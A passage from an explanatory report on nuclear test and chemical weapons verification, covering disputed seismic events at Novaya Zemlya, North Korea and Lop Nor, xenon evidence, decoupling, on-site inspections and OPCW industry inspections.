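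This was a fair objection, but the Norwegians had measured the size effect only at 1 to 3 cycles per second, where the ratio is less reliable. By 2002 they were somewhat more positive. *Observed Characteristics of Regional Seismic Phases and Implications for P/S Discrimination* (Ringdal, Kremenetskaya and Asming, 2002) described the ratio as promising at 6 to 8 cycles per second, if seismologists first calibrated it thoroughly for the region.

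The best evidence for an earthquake is the depth, which took years to work out. Schweitzer and Kennett (2002), in *Comparison of location procedures*, reread the records from 23 stations and concluded that the source was at least 10 kilometres down, and probably about 20. The result depended on both P and S times from Amderma, the nearest station, whose data did not arrive until weeks after the event. The seismograms also lacked the repeating pulses that an underwater explosion's gas bubble makes as it expands and contracts. Schweitzer had co-written the 1998 paper that called the source unresolved, but in the journal version of the 2002 study, Schweitzer and Kennett (2007) concluded that it was most likely an earthquake.

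### Eleven weeks to withdraw an accusation

Frode Ringdal, who directed the Norwegian centre, told the Pentagon by fax on 21 August that the event was at least 100 kilometres from the test site. *The Washington Times* reported the suspected test a week later, quoting the official who had received the fax. In early September the American intelligence committee accepted, in a classified report, that the event had happened at sea and had nothing to do with the test site. On 17 October a National Security Council official still told Smith that the event was "more likely than not explosive". In the meantime, Defense Department officials had objected to a conference talk by the data centre's director, and the organisers cancelled it.

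The CIA's director asked four outsiders to review the case: a former deputy director of the agency, two physicists and a vice president of Sandia National Laboratory. On 4 November the CIA (1997) announced their conclusion that the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had no connection with the activity on the islands, but that the seismic data could not show with certainty whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) noted that the government had taken more than two months to rule out a nuclear test.

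An Arms Control Association editorial, *Testing the CTB Regime*, called the panel's refusal to say "earthquake" inexplicable. One of the panel's physicists, Eugene Herrin, had told the *Washington Post* two weeks earlier that the event was an earthquake and not ambiguous. Still, the panel's wording seems defensible for November 1997, because the Norwegians knew the region as well as anyone and were just as cautious. The delay in clearing Russia of a nuclear test is much harder to defend. Sykes suspected that officials leaked the story to discredit the treaty shortly before President Clinton sent it to the Senate. He may be right about the leak, but the discarded stations and the wrong coordinates are enough to explain the original mistake.

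### Radioactive xenon as evidence

The North Korean dispute began with gas detected in the air rather than with a tremor. Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms produces several radioactive forms of xenon. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so after an underground explosion it can escape through cracks in the rock while most other radioactive products stay below. The treaty provides for 40 stations to measure xenon. The National Research Council reported that by February 2011, 26 of them were sending data to Vienna.

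Civilian plants also release xenon. Nuclear reactors leak small amounts. Some medical isotope plants release much more, because they irradiate uranium for several days and then dissolve it to extract molybdenum-99, which hospitals use for scans. Detecting a single xenon isotope may therefore show only that fission took place somewhere upwind.

Ratios between xenon isotopes can narrow down the source. Xenon-135 has a half-life of about nine hours, and xenon-133 has one of about five days. An explosion creates its fission products almost at once, so the fresh gas contains a lot of xenon-135. In a power reactor that has run for months, xenon-133 builds up while xenon-135 keeps decaying or absorbing neutrons, so the ratio of 135 to 133 is low. Medical isotope plants are harder to distinguish from explosions, because a few days of irradiation can leave a mixture closer to that of an explosion.

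The ratio also changes with time. After 30 hours, a sample of separated gas has lost about 90 per cent of its xenon-135 but only 15 per cent of its xenon-133. In principle, analysts can use this change to estimate when the fission happened, but the estimate depends on when the gas separated from the iodine in the rock, which keeps decaying into xenon. Comparing four xenon isotopes gives a more reliable result, but one or more are often too faint to measure by the time a cloud reaches a station.

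### De Geer's claim and the first search

In 2012 Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish radiochemist, argued that North Korea had carried out a small nuclear test in spring 2010. *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea* (Kim, Richards and colleagues, 2017) reports that he relied on detections of radioactive xenon and its decay products at four stations between 10 and 1,260 kilometres outside the country. Slides of the same title by Richards (2015) reproduce De Geer's table, which includes detections at Geojin in South Korea and at Takasaki and Okinawa in Japan. De Geer first proposed five possible days in April and May, and later papers settled on 11 May.

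Some of the evidence was barium, a solid that would normally stay underground. But barium also forms when a very short-lived xenon isotope decays, so it can turn up in air samples if that gas escapes quickly. Xenon-135 also pointed to recent fission, because little of it survives more than a few days. In an article for 38 North (2015), De Geer wrote that computer models of the winds fitted the arrival of the gas at all four stations, but only if the main xenon release came about 30 hours after the explosion. He suggested that the North Koreans had ventilated the tunnel before going back in. That is plausible, but the fit depends on this extra assumption.

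Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) looked for the explosion in seismic records from Mudanjiang (MDJ) in north-eastern China, the nearest station with open data. They used cross-correlation, which slides the recorded waves of a known North Korean test along a later record and calculates at each moment how well the two match. This method can detect signals weaker than the background noise. They found nothing on any of De Geer's five days and concluded that nobody had set off more than about a ton of explosive in firm contact with the rock near the test site then. Richards told State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University news site, that a false alarm could "start a war".

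### The tremor of 12 May

Two other seismologists, Zhang and Wen, then found an event at about 00:08:45 Universal Time on 12 May, nine minutes after the end of the period that Schaff's team had searched. They used data that were not public, from stations in the Chinese province of Jilin only 80 to 200 kilometres from the test site. In 2015 they reported a magnitude of 1.44 and a location less than a kilometre from the 2009 nuclear test. They identified the event as a nuclear explosion from its ratio of P to S waves, and estimated the yield at 2.9 tons, give or take 0.8.

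De Geer had favoured the afternoon of 11 May, but he reported that this timing, around midnight, improved the fit between the xenon data and the test site. Part of the wind modelling was done after the seismic result came out, so the modelling is not a fully independent check.

Kim and colleagues accepted that the event was real but not that it was an explosion. Using records from the Dongbei network, a group of temporary stations just north of the North Korean border, they located the event 4 to 10 kilometres south-west of the 2009 test. The seismologists Ford and Walter had pointed out that if Zhang and Wen's location and magnitude were right, the treaty's stations should have been able to detect the event by cross-correlation. The stations had not detected it, which fits a source further away or at a different depth.

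Next the team built a test from 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions recorded at MDJ. For each event they calculated the score

D = −4.33 + 14.43r₁ − 16.77r₂ − 12.04r₃ + 45.91r₄

where r₁ to r₄ are the logarithms of the P-to-S ratio at 6, 7, 8 and 9 cycles per second, measured from vertical and horizontal motion together. They chose the weights to push the two groups as far apart as possible relative to their scatter. A positive score means an explosion and a negative one an earthquake. All 24 events came out right, and the team put the chance of an error at 0.57 per cent.

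Twenty-four events are too few to measure an error rate that low, so the team calculated it by assuming that the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The two averages are about 5.1 standard deviations apart, so the dividing line is about 2.5 from each, and 0.57 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. If the real scatter is wider than these events suggest, the error rate will be higher.

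The 12 May event scored as an earthquake at the two Dongbei stations with the clearest records. But the team could not test it at MDJ, where waves from another event had covered the signal, and they had no Dongbei records of earthquakes, so they had to apply a formula from one station to records from others. They checked this approach on Dongbei records of North Korea's 2006 and 2009 tests, and the formula classified both as explosions. They also read Zhang and Wen's measurements, which covered only vertical motion, off a published graph and applied a separate formula they had built for vertical records. It correctly classified the three earthquakes and two nuclear tests on the graph, and it classified the disputed event as an earthquake.

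One result, however, slightly favoured an explosion. Above 11 cycles per second, the event's ratio moved towards those of explosions, although the two known tests had still higher ratios at the same stations. The team also thought Zhang and Wen's error margin on the yield was far too small. They estimated that the yield, if the event was an explosion, was about a ton, with an uncertainty of perhaps a factor of five.

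### Where the North Korean dispute stands

The disagreement continues. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* (2025) used data from the same Dongbei network and again classified the event as a small explosion, within 2 kilometres of the 2009 test site. The study built its own reference set of earthquakes and explosions and checked them against satellite images. It found that the P-to-S test depends on magnitude and noise and varies between stations, so analysts should classify an event separately at each station. This challenges the weakest part of Kim's method, which applies a formula from MDJ to other stations.

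Even if the 2025 study is right, a few tons is well within the range of chemical explosives, so only the xenon could show that the blast was nuclear. An analyst in The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* thought a nuclear test was a reasonable hypothesis but not more likely than not. *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015), also from 38 North, reviewed satellite images from 2009 to 2011, which added to the suspicion but were inconclusive.

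The best argument for a test is that fresh xenon coincided with a tremor so near the site. North Korea has a magnitude 4 earthquake every few years, and by the usual rule of thumb magnitude 1.5 earthquakes are about 300 times as common. If they were spread evenly across the country, one would occur within 10 kilometres of the test site about every four years, so the chance on any given day would be less than one in a thousand. By this very crude estimate, the coincidence is about as striking as the one at Novaya Zemlya, where the tremor was almost certainly an earthquake. However, an earthquake on 12 May would not explain the xenon. On the published evidence, a secret test is possible but unproven.

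### What open data could settle

In 1997 a government made the accusation and outside experts corrected it. They used the data centre's public bulletin and stations such as Kevo, although many American researchers could not get the official network's seismograms. In 2010 an independent scientist made the claim, and other independent scientists tested it. Data from outside the official network mattered again, but some of the most useful records, including Zhang and Wen's seismograms, were unavailable, so Kim's team had to take numbers from a graph.

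Open data worked better in 1997 mainly because the question was easier. The test site and the real source were more than 100 kilometres apart, so data from one more station could tell them apart. The locations proposed for the 2010 event are only a few kilometres apart, and its signals were about 300 times smaller than those of North Korea's first nuclear test. Two teams used the same network and reached opposite conclusions. Kim and colleagues suggest that an on-site inspection could resolve such a disagreement, but the treaty is not in force and North Korea has not signed it.

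## The alleged Chinese nuclear test of June 2020

On 5 February 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly tested nuclear weapons, including once on 22 June 2020. According to the text the United States circulated, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), he added that China was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He also said that China hid its tests by decoupling, setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal.

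In 2019 the U.S. State Department said that China had probably carried out tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons in 2018, but it did not allege a violation. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, describes DiNanno's charge as the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty.

DiNanno gave no evidence. On 17 February his colleague Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented some at a Washington think tank. A seismic station at Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which Yeaw placed at China's Lop Nor test site, about 720 kilometres away. He said there was very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* reported that he also ruled out an earthquake and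 a mining blast. Six days later in Geneva, he made the more defensible claim that the event was a "probable explosion", according to Newsday.

China called the accusation completely groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, although his energy secretary later said that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

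### Two statements from Vienna

On 6 February, Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said that the monitoring network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. On 17 February, he said that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 Universal Time (CTBTO, 2026), which seems at first to contradict his earlier statement. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) finds it unclear why the second statement came more than ten days after the first.

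Both statements can be true, because the network can detect an event without being able to identify it as a nuclear test. Floyd said the network could identify tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that these two events were far too small for anyone to determine their cause with confidence from the network's data alone. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (Floyd, 2026), a speech to the same Geneva conference, he compared 500 tonnes to the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which were 30 to 50 times as powerful. He sometimes called 500 tonnes the limit for detecting tests, but it is better understood as a limit for identifying them, because the network detects much smaller events.

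The figure is also general. Near a known test site, analysts can detect smaller explosions by cross-correlation, using past explosions as templates. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who thought this might allow the network to detect explosions of a few tons or less. Identifying such explosions would still be harder than detecting them.

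China overstated what Floyd's first statement showed. Its ambassador in Vienna said the statement fully demonstrated that the accusation was groundless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). But a network that can't identify explosions below 500 tonnes can't rule out a smaller one.

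The second statement is awkward for the United States because it gives coordinates that Osugi puts well over 100 kilometres from the test site and nearly 60 kilometres from each other. These distances do not rule out a Chinese test, because NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic institute, found the signals at only one station and said that it could not locate the source precisely. In the Kara Sea case, one more station was enough to rule out the Russian test site. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German think tank SWP, says that national monitoring stations also recorded the 2020 event and that it took place beneath the Chinese site. If so, publishing those stations' records would help a great deal.

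### One explosion or two events

Yeaw spoke of a single explosion, but the CTBTO reported two events. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) explains that an underground explosion can leave a cavity that collapses soon afterwards. Two small earthquakes can also occur close together. SWP treats the second signal as a collapse and counts it as evidence for a test. But a collapse would have to be in the same place as the explosion, and the published coordinates don't support that, though they are too imprecise to rule it out.

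In a post quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, the seismologist Steven Gibbons pointed out a related problem in the seismogram that the United States released. It shows another signal, from a similar direction, about 10 seconds before the one that American officials had lined up with the first waves from known earthquakes. Gibbons had not yet drawn a conclusion.

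The earlier signal matters because the case for an explosion depends on comparing P waves with S waves. At about 8 kilometres a second, a P wave takes 90 seconds to travel the 720 kilometres to Makanchi. An S wave, at 60 per cent of that speed, takes 150 seconds. Each event's P and S waves therefore arrived about a minute apart, but the two events were only 12 seconds apart. Waves from the first event were probably still arriving when those from the second began to arrive, so the P-to-S ratio measured for either event may partly reflect the other.

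### What independent analysts found

Ben Dando, who heads seismology and verification at NORSAR, told NPR that the wave ratios were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and the data came from a single station, so he thought a natural event was still possible. "I would not say that there's really strong conclusive evidence," he said in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). NORSAR also noted in its release that natural earthquakes can produce similar patterns, particularly when the observations come from one station.

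The Nevada studies support his caution, since even the best single station there misclassified about 4 per cent of earthquakes as explosions. Makanchi may do better, but Yeaw's near certainty would require a much lower error rate, and the United States has not published one for that station.

Even if the event was an explosion, it might not have been nuclear. Yeaw said the signals indicated a single charge. That is a reasonable argument against an ordinary mining blast, but not against a chemical explosion fired all at once. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told Science that a chemical explosion of only a few tons could have caused the shaking. He saw nothing in the released information that was unique to an explosion, to a nuclear device or to the Chinese test site. When Osugi wrote in March, nobody had announced finding radioactive evidence.

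Satellite images did not help much either. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They had only two images, covering one part of a large site, and a test inside an existing tunnel might leave nothing visible on the surface. They concluded that the images gave no indication of a test but were inconclusive.

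They also searched public earthquake catalogues and found no event at the site that day. The closest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away at 6:38 in the evening local time, 80 minutes after the alleged test. They thought it was unlikely to be related.

### Reprocessing the records

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, looked for smaller events that the data centre might have missed. He reprocessed the network's records for 21 to 23 June over a large area of western China and its surroundings. He applied cross-correlation, the template-matching method that Schaff's team had used on North Korea, with 76 events from the data centre's reviewed bulletin as templates.

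Kitov found 30 events in the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Only one, a magnitude 3.87 event at 10:38 Universal Time, was already in the reviewed bulletin. Its time matches that of the magnitude 4.1 event that Rodgers and Bermudez had found. Kitov ruled it out as the alleged test because it was too strong. Twenty of the 30 events fell between 06:00 and 15:00 Universal Time, and most were in places with a history of activity, which suggested to him that the majority came from open-pit mining and other industry.

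Kitov did not identify any of the 30 events as a nuclear test. The news reports he worked from gave only the date, so he did not know to look at 09:18. Software had produced the list, so an analyst would also have to check the events. Finding no match at 09:18 would have been only weak evidence that there was no test. At stations within a few hundred kilometres, a template works only for events within several kilometres of the one it was made from, and he had spaced his templates much more widely. The templates also appear to date from 2003 or later, so none would have come from a Chinese nuclear test, the last of which was in 1996.

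His count still gives a rough base rate. If the ten events a day in his search area were spread evenly, about one would fall within 100 kilometres of the test site every two days. The true rate near the site is probably lower, because the events cluster elsewhere. Even so, a small tremor somewhere in the region on a given day is unremarkable in itself.

Seismologists have had much more success identifying larger events in the area. The magnitude 4.3 event near Lop Nor in 2003, which they eventually identified as an earthquake, made waves about 35 times as large as those of a magnitude 2.75 event. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (2022) examines how a later event there was detected, located and identified as natural. With a larger event, analysts can compare records from many stations and several kinds of evidence, while the public case about June 2020 depends on one weak record.

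### What decoupling does to the evidence

An explosion in firm contact with rock shakes it strongly. In a large cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the gas pressure, so less of it leaves as seismic waves. Distant stations then record a signal like that of a much smaller explosion.

The United States and the Soviet Union both tried decoupling during the Cold War. In the strongest effect on record, an American nuclear explosion of about 400 tons in a Mississippi salt dome looked roughly 70 times smaller than it was. In its 2012 report, the National Research Council panel expected a reduction of only 20 to 40 times in hard rock. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nor geologically suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. But Liang notes that China's known tests there were in granite and other rock, so the lower range seems the better guide.

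Decoupling also has limits as a way to hide a test. The panel pointed out that a country could not be sure how much the cavity would weaken the signal, so each test would risk detection. Kitov adds that radioactive material may escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal an explosion that seismometers missed. Excavation may show up in satellite images, and people involved may talk.

Decoupling makes an explosion's size very uncertain. Yeaw said the 2020 signal would correspond to a nuclear explosion of about 10 tons in firm contact with hard rock. NORSAR's range was 3 to 15 tonnes. Multiplying that range by the panel's factors for hard rock gives 60 to 600 tonnes. Dando, starting from a looser estimate of tens of tons, thought a decoupled explosion could have been in the hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

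None of these calculations shows that decoupling took place. SWP multiplies the 10-ton estimate by 20 to 40, gets 200 to 400 tons, and argues that an explosion this large was probably nuclear because permitted experiments are smaller. The argument is circular because SWP gets the high yield by assuming a decoupled test, then uses that yield as evidence of one. Without that assumption, the same signal fits a chemical explosion of several tons or a small earthquake. SWP itself finds the evidence inconclusive, though it thinks Germany should seriously consider that China may have broken the ban.

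More generally, when a country is accused of decoupling, almost no seismic record would count against the charge. A strong signal would suggest an ordinary test, and a weak one could suggest a hidden test. The accuser therefore needs other evidence that a cavity existed or that someone planned to use it.

### Evidence that may still be secret

The United States may have such evidence. Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, finds the accusation highly credible. He once held DiNanno's job and, in Trump's first term, helped prepare the government's reports on other countries' compliance. He argues that officials must have had other intelligence, because seismometers could not have shown that China was preparing for tests of hundreds of tons.

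He also points to the government's 2020 compliance report, which officials drafted before the alleged test. It raised concerns about extensive digging at Lop Nor and about China frequently blocking data from its own monitoring stations. In March 2026, according to UNITED24 Media, *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests at Lop Nor in recent years.

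These are reasons to take the charge seriously, but outsiders can't check the intelligence, and Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether any existed beyond the seismic readings. Ford also has a stake in the policy debate because he had argued for small American nuclear tests before the accusation became public. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, noted on 17 February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation.

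It would help to know how the Americans picked out 22 June. If intelligence had already pointed to a test at that hour, a matching tremor would strongly support the claim. If analysts instead searched years of records for something that looked like an explosion near Lop Nor, they would probably have found a few such events even if China had tested nothing in those years.

### The September 2026 experiment

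On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground at its Nevada site to improve the detection of small decoupled nuclear tests. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that the explosion released tracers and that researchers would use the data to check their models and refine their detection software. Tracers can show how gas from an explosion moves through rock, which matters for finding radioactive evidence of a test.

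The experiment may be part of a series that Los Alamos National Laboratory and several partners are running at the same site. In October 2023 they set off 16.3 tonnes of chemical explosives in an underground chamber, and they planned two more explosions for 2026 and 2027. They are recording the results with seismic, sound, gas and other sensors.

This work addresses a gap, because seismologists have very few decoupled explosions on which to measure how often they would miss one. Results from Nevada may not apply directly to Lop Nor because the rock and the paths to the stations are different. Better models might help analysts reinterpret the Makanchi record, but they would still have data from only one station.

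### How an inspection would work

If the test-ban treaty were in force, the United States could ask China to explain the event, directly or through the CTBTO. It could also request an on-site inspection based on data from the international network, its own intelligence or both. At least 30 of the 51 member states on the treaty's Executive Council would have to vote to approve the request, so an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against.

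Even then, the location would be a problem. An inspection may cover at most 1,000 square kilometres, which is a circle about 36 kilometres across. That is too small to include both of the CTBTO's locations, let alone the test site as well. The United States would have to use its own information to choose where the inspectors should look.

Once there, inspectors could measure small changes in gravity and in how well the ground conducts electricity, either of which might reveal a cavity. They could also send vibrations into the ground and record how the vibrations travel. According to Science, the CTBTO planned to try out such instruments in a simulated inspection in Namibia in 2026. Soon after a test, inspectors could also look for radioactive xenon, which would be gone after six years, though a cavity might remain.

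No inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 specific states. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, which made the accusation, and China. The others are those of Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

China could invite inspectors. Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, proposes an international team with American members, but thinks China is unlikely to agree. SWP reports that the Biden administration invited observers from the other four long-established nuclear powers to its Nevada test site, and that China and Russia declined. Yeaw says China has also refused to allow seismic stations as close to its Lop Nor test site as the United States allows to its own.

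Sharing existing data would be easier. The seismologist Paul Richards told Science that China's earthquake agency surely has more detailed records of the 2020 events, from a large network that is mostly closed to outsiders. He suggested encouraging China to point foreign researchers to those records. Openly available records from one Chinese station, Urumqi, had helped clear China of suspicion over the 2003 earthquake.

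## Inspecting chemical plants that make legal products

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon largely by purpose, so a toxic chemical can count as one without being on any control list. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists once studied as a possible painkiller and that is not on the treaty's lists. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty's inspections. Its director-general replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon, as he recounted in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

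Under the same rule, police may use tear gas against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. By the end of 2024, 137 states had declared that they held riot control agents, mostly tear gases. States don't have to accept regular inspections of these stocks, so the OPCW cannot verify that the stocks are only for riot control, as its director-general acknowledged in *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

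Inspectors can check whether a company's equipment, stocks and paperwork fit the products it says it makes, but they can't observe its intentions. They have to do this checking across much of the civilian chemical industry.

### Three schedules and a much larger fourth group

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, roughly by how much lawful industry uses them. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent VX. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene.

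A fourth group, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals. They are open to inspection because some of their equipment could also make toxic chemicals. Governments must declare a site if it made more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

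OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declarable sites at the end of 2024, of which 5,072 were large enough to inspect. The table combines figures from OPCW (2025) with thresholds from the UK government guide *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The last column is the number of sites divided by the number of inspections.

| Category | Yearly amount that makes a site inspectable | Inspectable sites | Inspections in 2024 | Years to cover every site at that pace |
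|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared production | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | More than 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other production facilities | More than 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |

Inspectors carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, but only about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021. They carried out 200 in 2025, and the OPCW plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In March 2026 the director-general warned that travel costs and poor security in some countries might prevent the OPCW from completing that year's inspections.

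### Declaring and selecting a site

Each year governments send the OPCW a declaration of what their plants did in the previous year. For some scheduled chemicals, they also declare what they expect the plants to do in the next year. Many governments send their declarations late. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 72 governments met the deadline of 31 March 2026, including six with nothing to declare. The year before, 76 were on time and another 25 declared late.

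The declarations also contradict each other. When one country exports a scheduled chemical to another, both may have to report it. Of the 807 transfers in 2023 that were large enough to require declaration, 567 (70 per cent) showed discrepancies. A missing shipment could mean that someone diverted the chemical to a weapons programme, but discrepancies are so common that a single one is very weak evidence of diversion.

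The OPCW chooses sites using algorithms based on how much risk a site appears to pose and when inspectors last visited. British officials report that inspectors visit their Schedule 1 sites every two or three years on average and their Schedule 2 sites every three or four. They can't give a typical interval for the other two groups.

### What inspectors do at a plant

A Schedule 1 inspection requires at least 24 hours' notice, a Schedule 2 inspection at least 48 hours, and an inspection of a Schedule 3 site or other production facility at least five days. A team usually has two to four inspectors, and government officials escort them throughout. The inspectors have up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site, but only 24 at the other two types of site with five days' notice.

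The inspectors check that the declaration is accurate, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals to a forbidden purpose. The company first briefs them on the site and its products. They then walk through the production units, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment plant, and may ask to see disused buildings. They also look at safety equipment and medical facilities, and check whether the laboratory's instruments fit the work the company describes.

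Next they compare what they have seen with the company's records. At sites with scheduled chemicals, they calculate a mass balance:

expected stock = opening stock + production + purchases − consumption − sales − waste − losses

Suppose a plant starts the year with 20 tonnes of a chemical and buys 500. It uses 470 tonnes, sells 30 and sends 5 to a waste contractor, so it should have 15 tonnes left. If inspectors find 14, they need an explanation for the missing tonne, which could be anything from a faulty meter to theft. The figures come from separate documents, such as production logs, invoices and delivery notes, so a mistake in one often shows up when inspectors compare it with the others.

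The team can record three grades of problem. The mildest is a request for further information, typically because the declaration has the wrong address or an outdated product code. The next is an "issue requiring further attention", such as an undeclared production unit or a badly wrong quantity. The most serious is an "uncertainty", which means that missing records or limited access prevented the inspectors from ruling out diversion or the production of Schedule 1 chemicals. An uncertainty is not a finding that the plant made weapons.

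In 2024 the inspectors recorded no uncertainties. They asked for further information after 108 of the 200 inspections and recorded issues requiring further attention at 11. Mistakes in the declarations led to three other visits, to facilities that did not qualify for inspection. The rate of issues requiring further attention has barely changed since 2018, when OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) recorded them at 13 of 241 inspections.

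### Matching a sample with a known spectrum

Inspections rarely include sampling. Six of the 200 inspections in 2024 did, and none did in 2021 or 2022. Plant staff collect the samples while the inspectors watch, and the samples are normally analyzed at the site or nearby.

The main instrument combines a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph turns the sample to vapour and sends it through a long, narrow tube, and different compounds take different times to come out. The mass spectrometer then breaks up each compound and measures the masses of the fragments, which form a pattern called a mass spectrum. Software compares both the travel time and the spectrum with the OPCW's library, which held mass spectra for 4,711 chemicals at the end of 2024.

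A match can be false because related molecules often break into similar fragments. A larger library also gives more opportunities for a chance match. Suppose a sample contains 50 harmless compounds, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of resembling any one library entry closely enough to count as a match. Comparing all 50 with 4,700 entries takes 235,000 comparisons and produces about 2.4 false matches on average. If the travel time must match too, and this happens by chance once in 100 cases, the average falls to about 0.02. But compounds with similar structures may also have similar travel times, so the two tests are not fully independent.

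Sometimes a scheduled chemical is present for an innocent reason. Industrial reactions make by-products, so a trace of the chemical may be an impurity in a lawful product. A poster from OPCW's laboratory, from about 2014, describes process impurities and false positives as the biggest challenge in sampling and analysis. It also calls chemical analysis "unambiguous evidence" that a scheduled chemical is present, which seems too strong. The agenda for a later meeting of OPCW's scientific advisers included a briefing on resolving ambiguous identifications.

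A full analysis of a sample could reveal a company's trade secrets, so the company may require inspectors to run the instrument in a restricted mode. Analysts then cannot use the large commercial libraries, which contain spectra of ordinary chemicals. If a compound looks somewhat like a scheduled chemical, they have fewer ways to check whether a harmless chemical matches better. With or without this restriction, they can also miss a violation if the chemical is not in the OPCW's library.

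### Controls, split samples and outside laboratories

Chemists check for contamination by testing blanks, which are samples prepared without the chemical of interest. If a blank tests positive, the chemical probably came from the equipment or the handling. A positive control, which contains a known chemical, shows whether the method can detect that chemical. Laboratories should not know which samples are controls, since knowing might affect how carefully they treat them. Inspectors also calibrate their instruments with a standard mixture from the OPCW.

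The inspectors divide each sample into eight portions. The inspected state keeps one so it has its own material if it disputes the result. The inspectors analyze two at the site and keep five in case the OPCW decides to send some elsewhere. If it does, at least two independent laboratories analyze them. Two laboratories are unlikely to make the same random mistake, but both would correctly find a contaminant that got into the sample before the inspectors divided it, so the blanks are still needed.

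Outside laboratories must be accredited and keep passing OPCW's proficiency tests, as OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains. These tests cover sample handling and reporting as well as analysis. A laboratory that fails may have its designation suspended or withdrawn, which bars it from receiving real samples. By the end of 2024, 30 laboratories in 25 countries were designated for environmental samples and 18 in 14 countries for biomedical samples, such as blood.

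The tests do catch weak performance. In January 2015, eight of the 21 designated laboratories were suspended after poor results, according to OPCW's *Verification* (2015), a report by a working group of its scientific advisers. These suspensions can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate, because a laboratory could also have failed by missing a chemical or documenting its work badly. In its public description of the tests, OPCW does not explain how much a false positive counts against a laboratory. Governments would need to know this to judge how much the tests encourage laboratories to be cautious about reporting a match.

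### Managed access

Companies can also protect secrets by controlling what inspectors see, which the treaty calls managed access. They may cover equipment, remove unrelated papers, log off computers or let only some of the team into a sensitive area. They can also let inspectors pick some buildings or filing cabinets at random instead of searching them all. If one of 20 cabinets held incriminating papers and the inspectors chose five, they would have a 25 per cent chance of picking the right one.

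The company must still show that its work is lawful. British officials advise firms to use managed access sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions. An innocent company with valuable secrets may therefore look worse than one without them. Inspectors may record an uncertainty if the restrictions prevent them from reaching a conclusion.

### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

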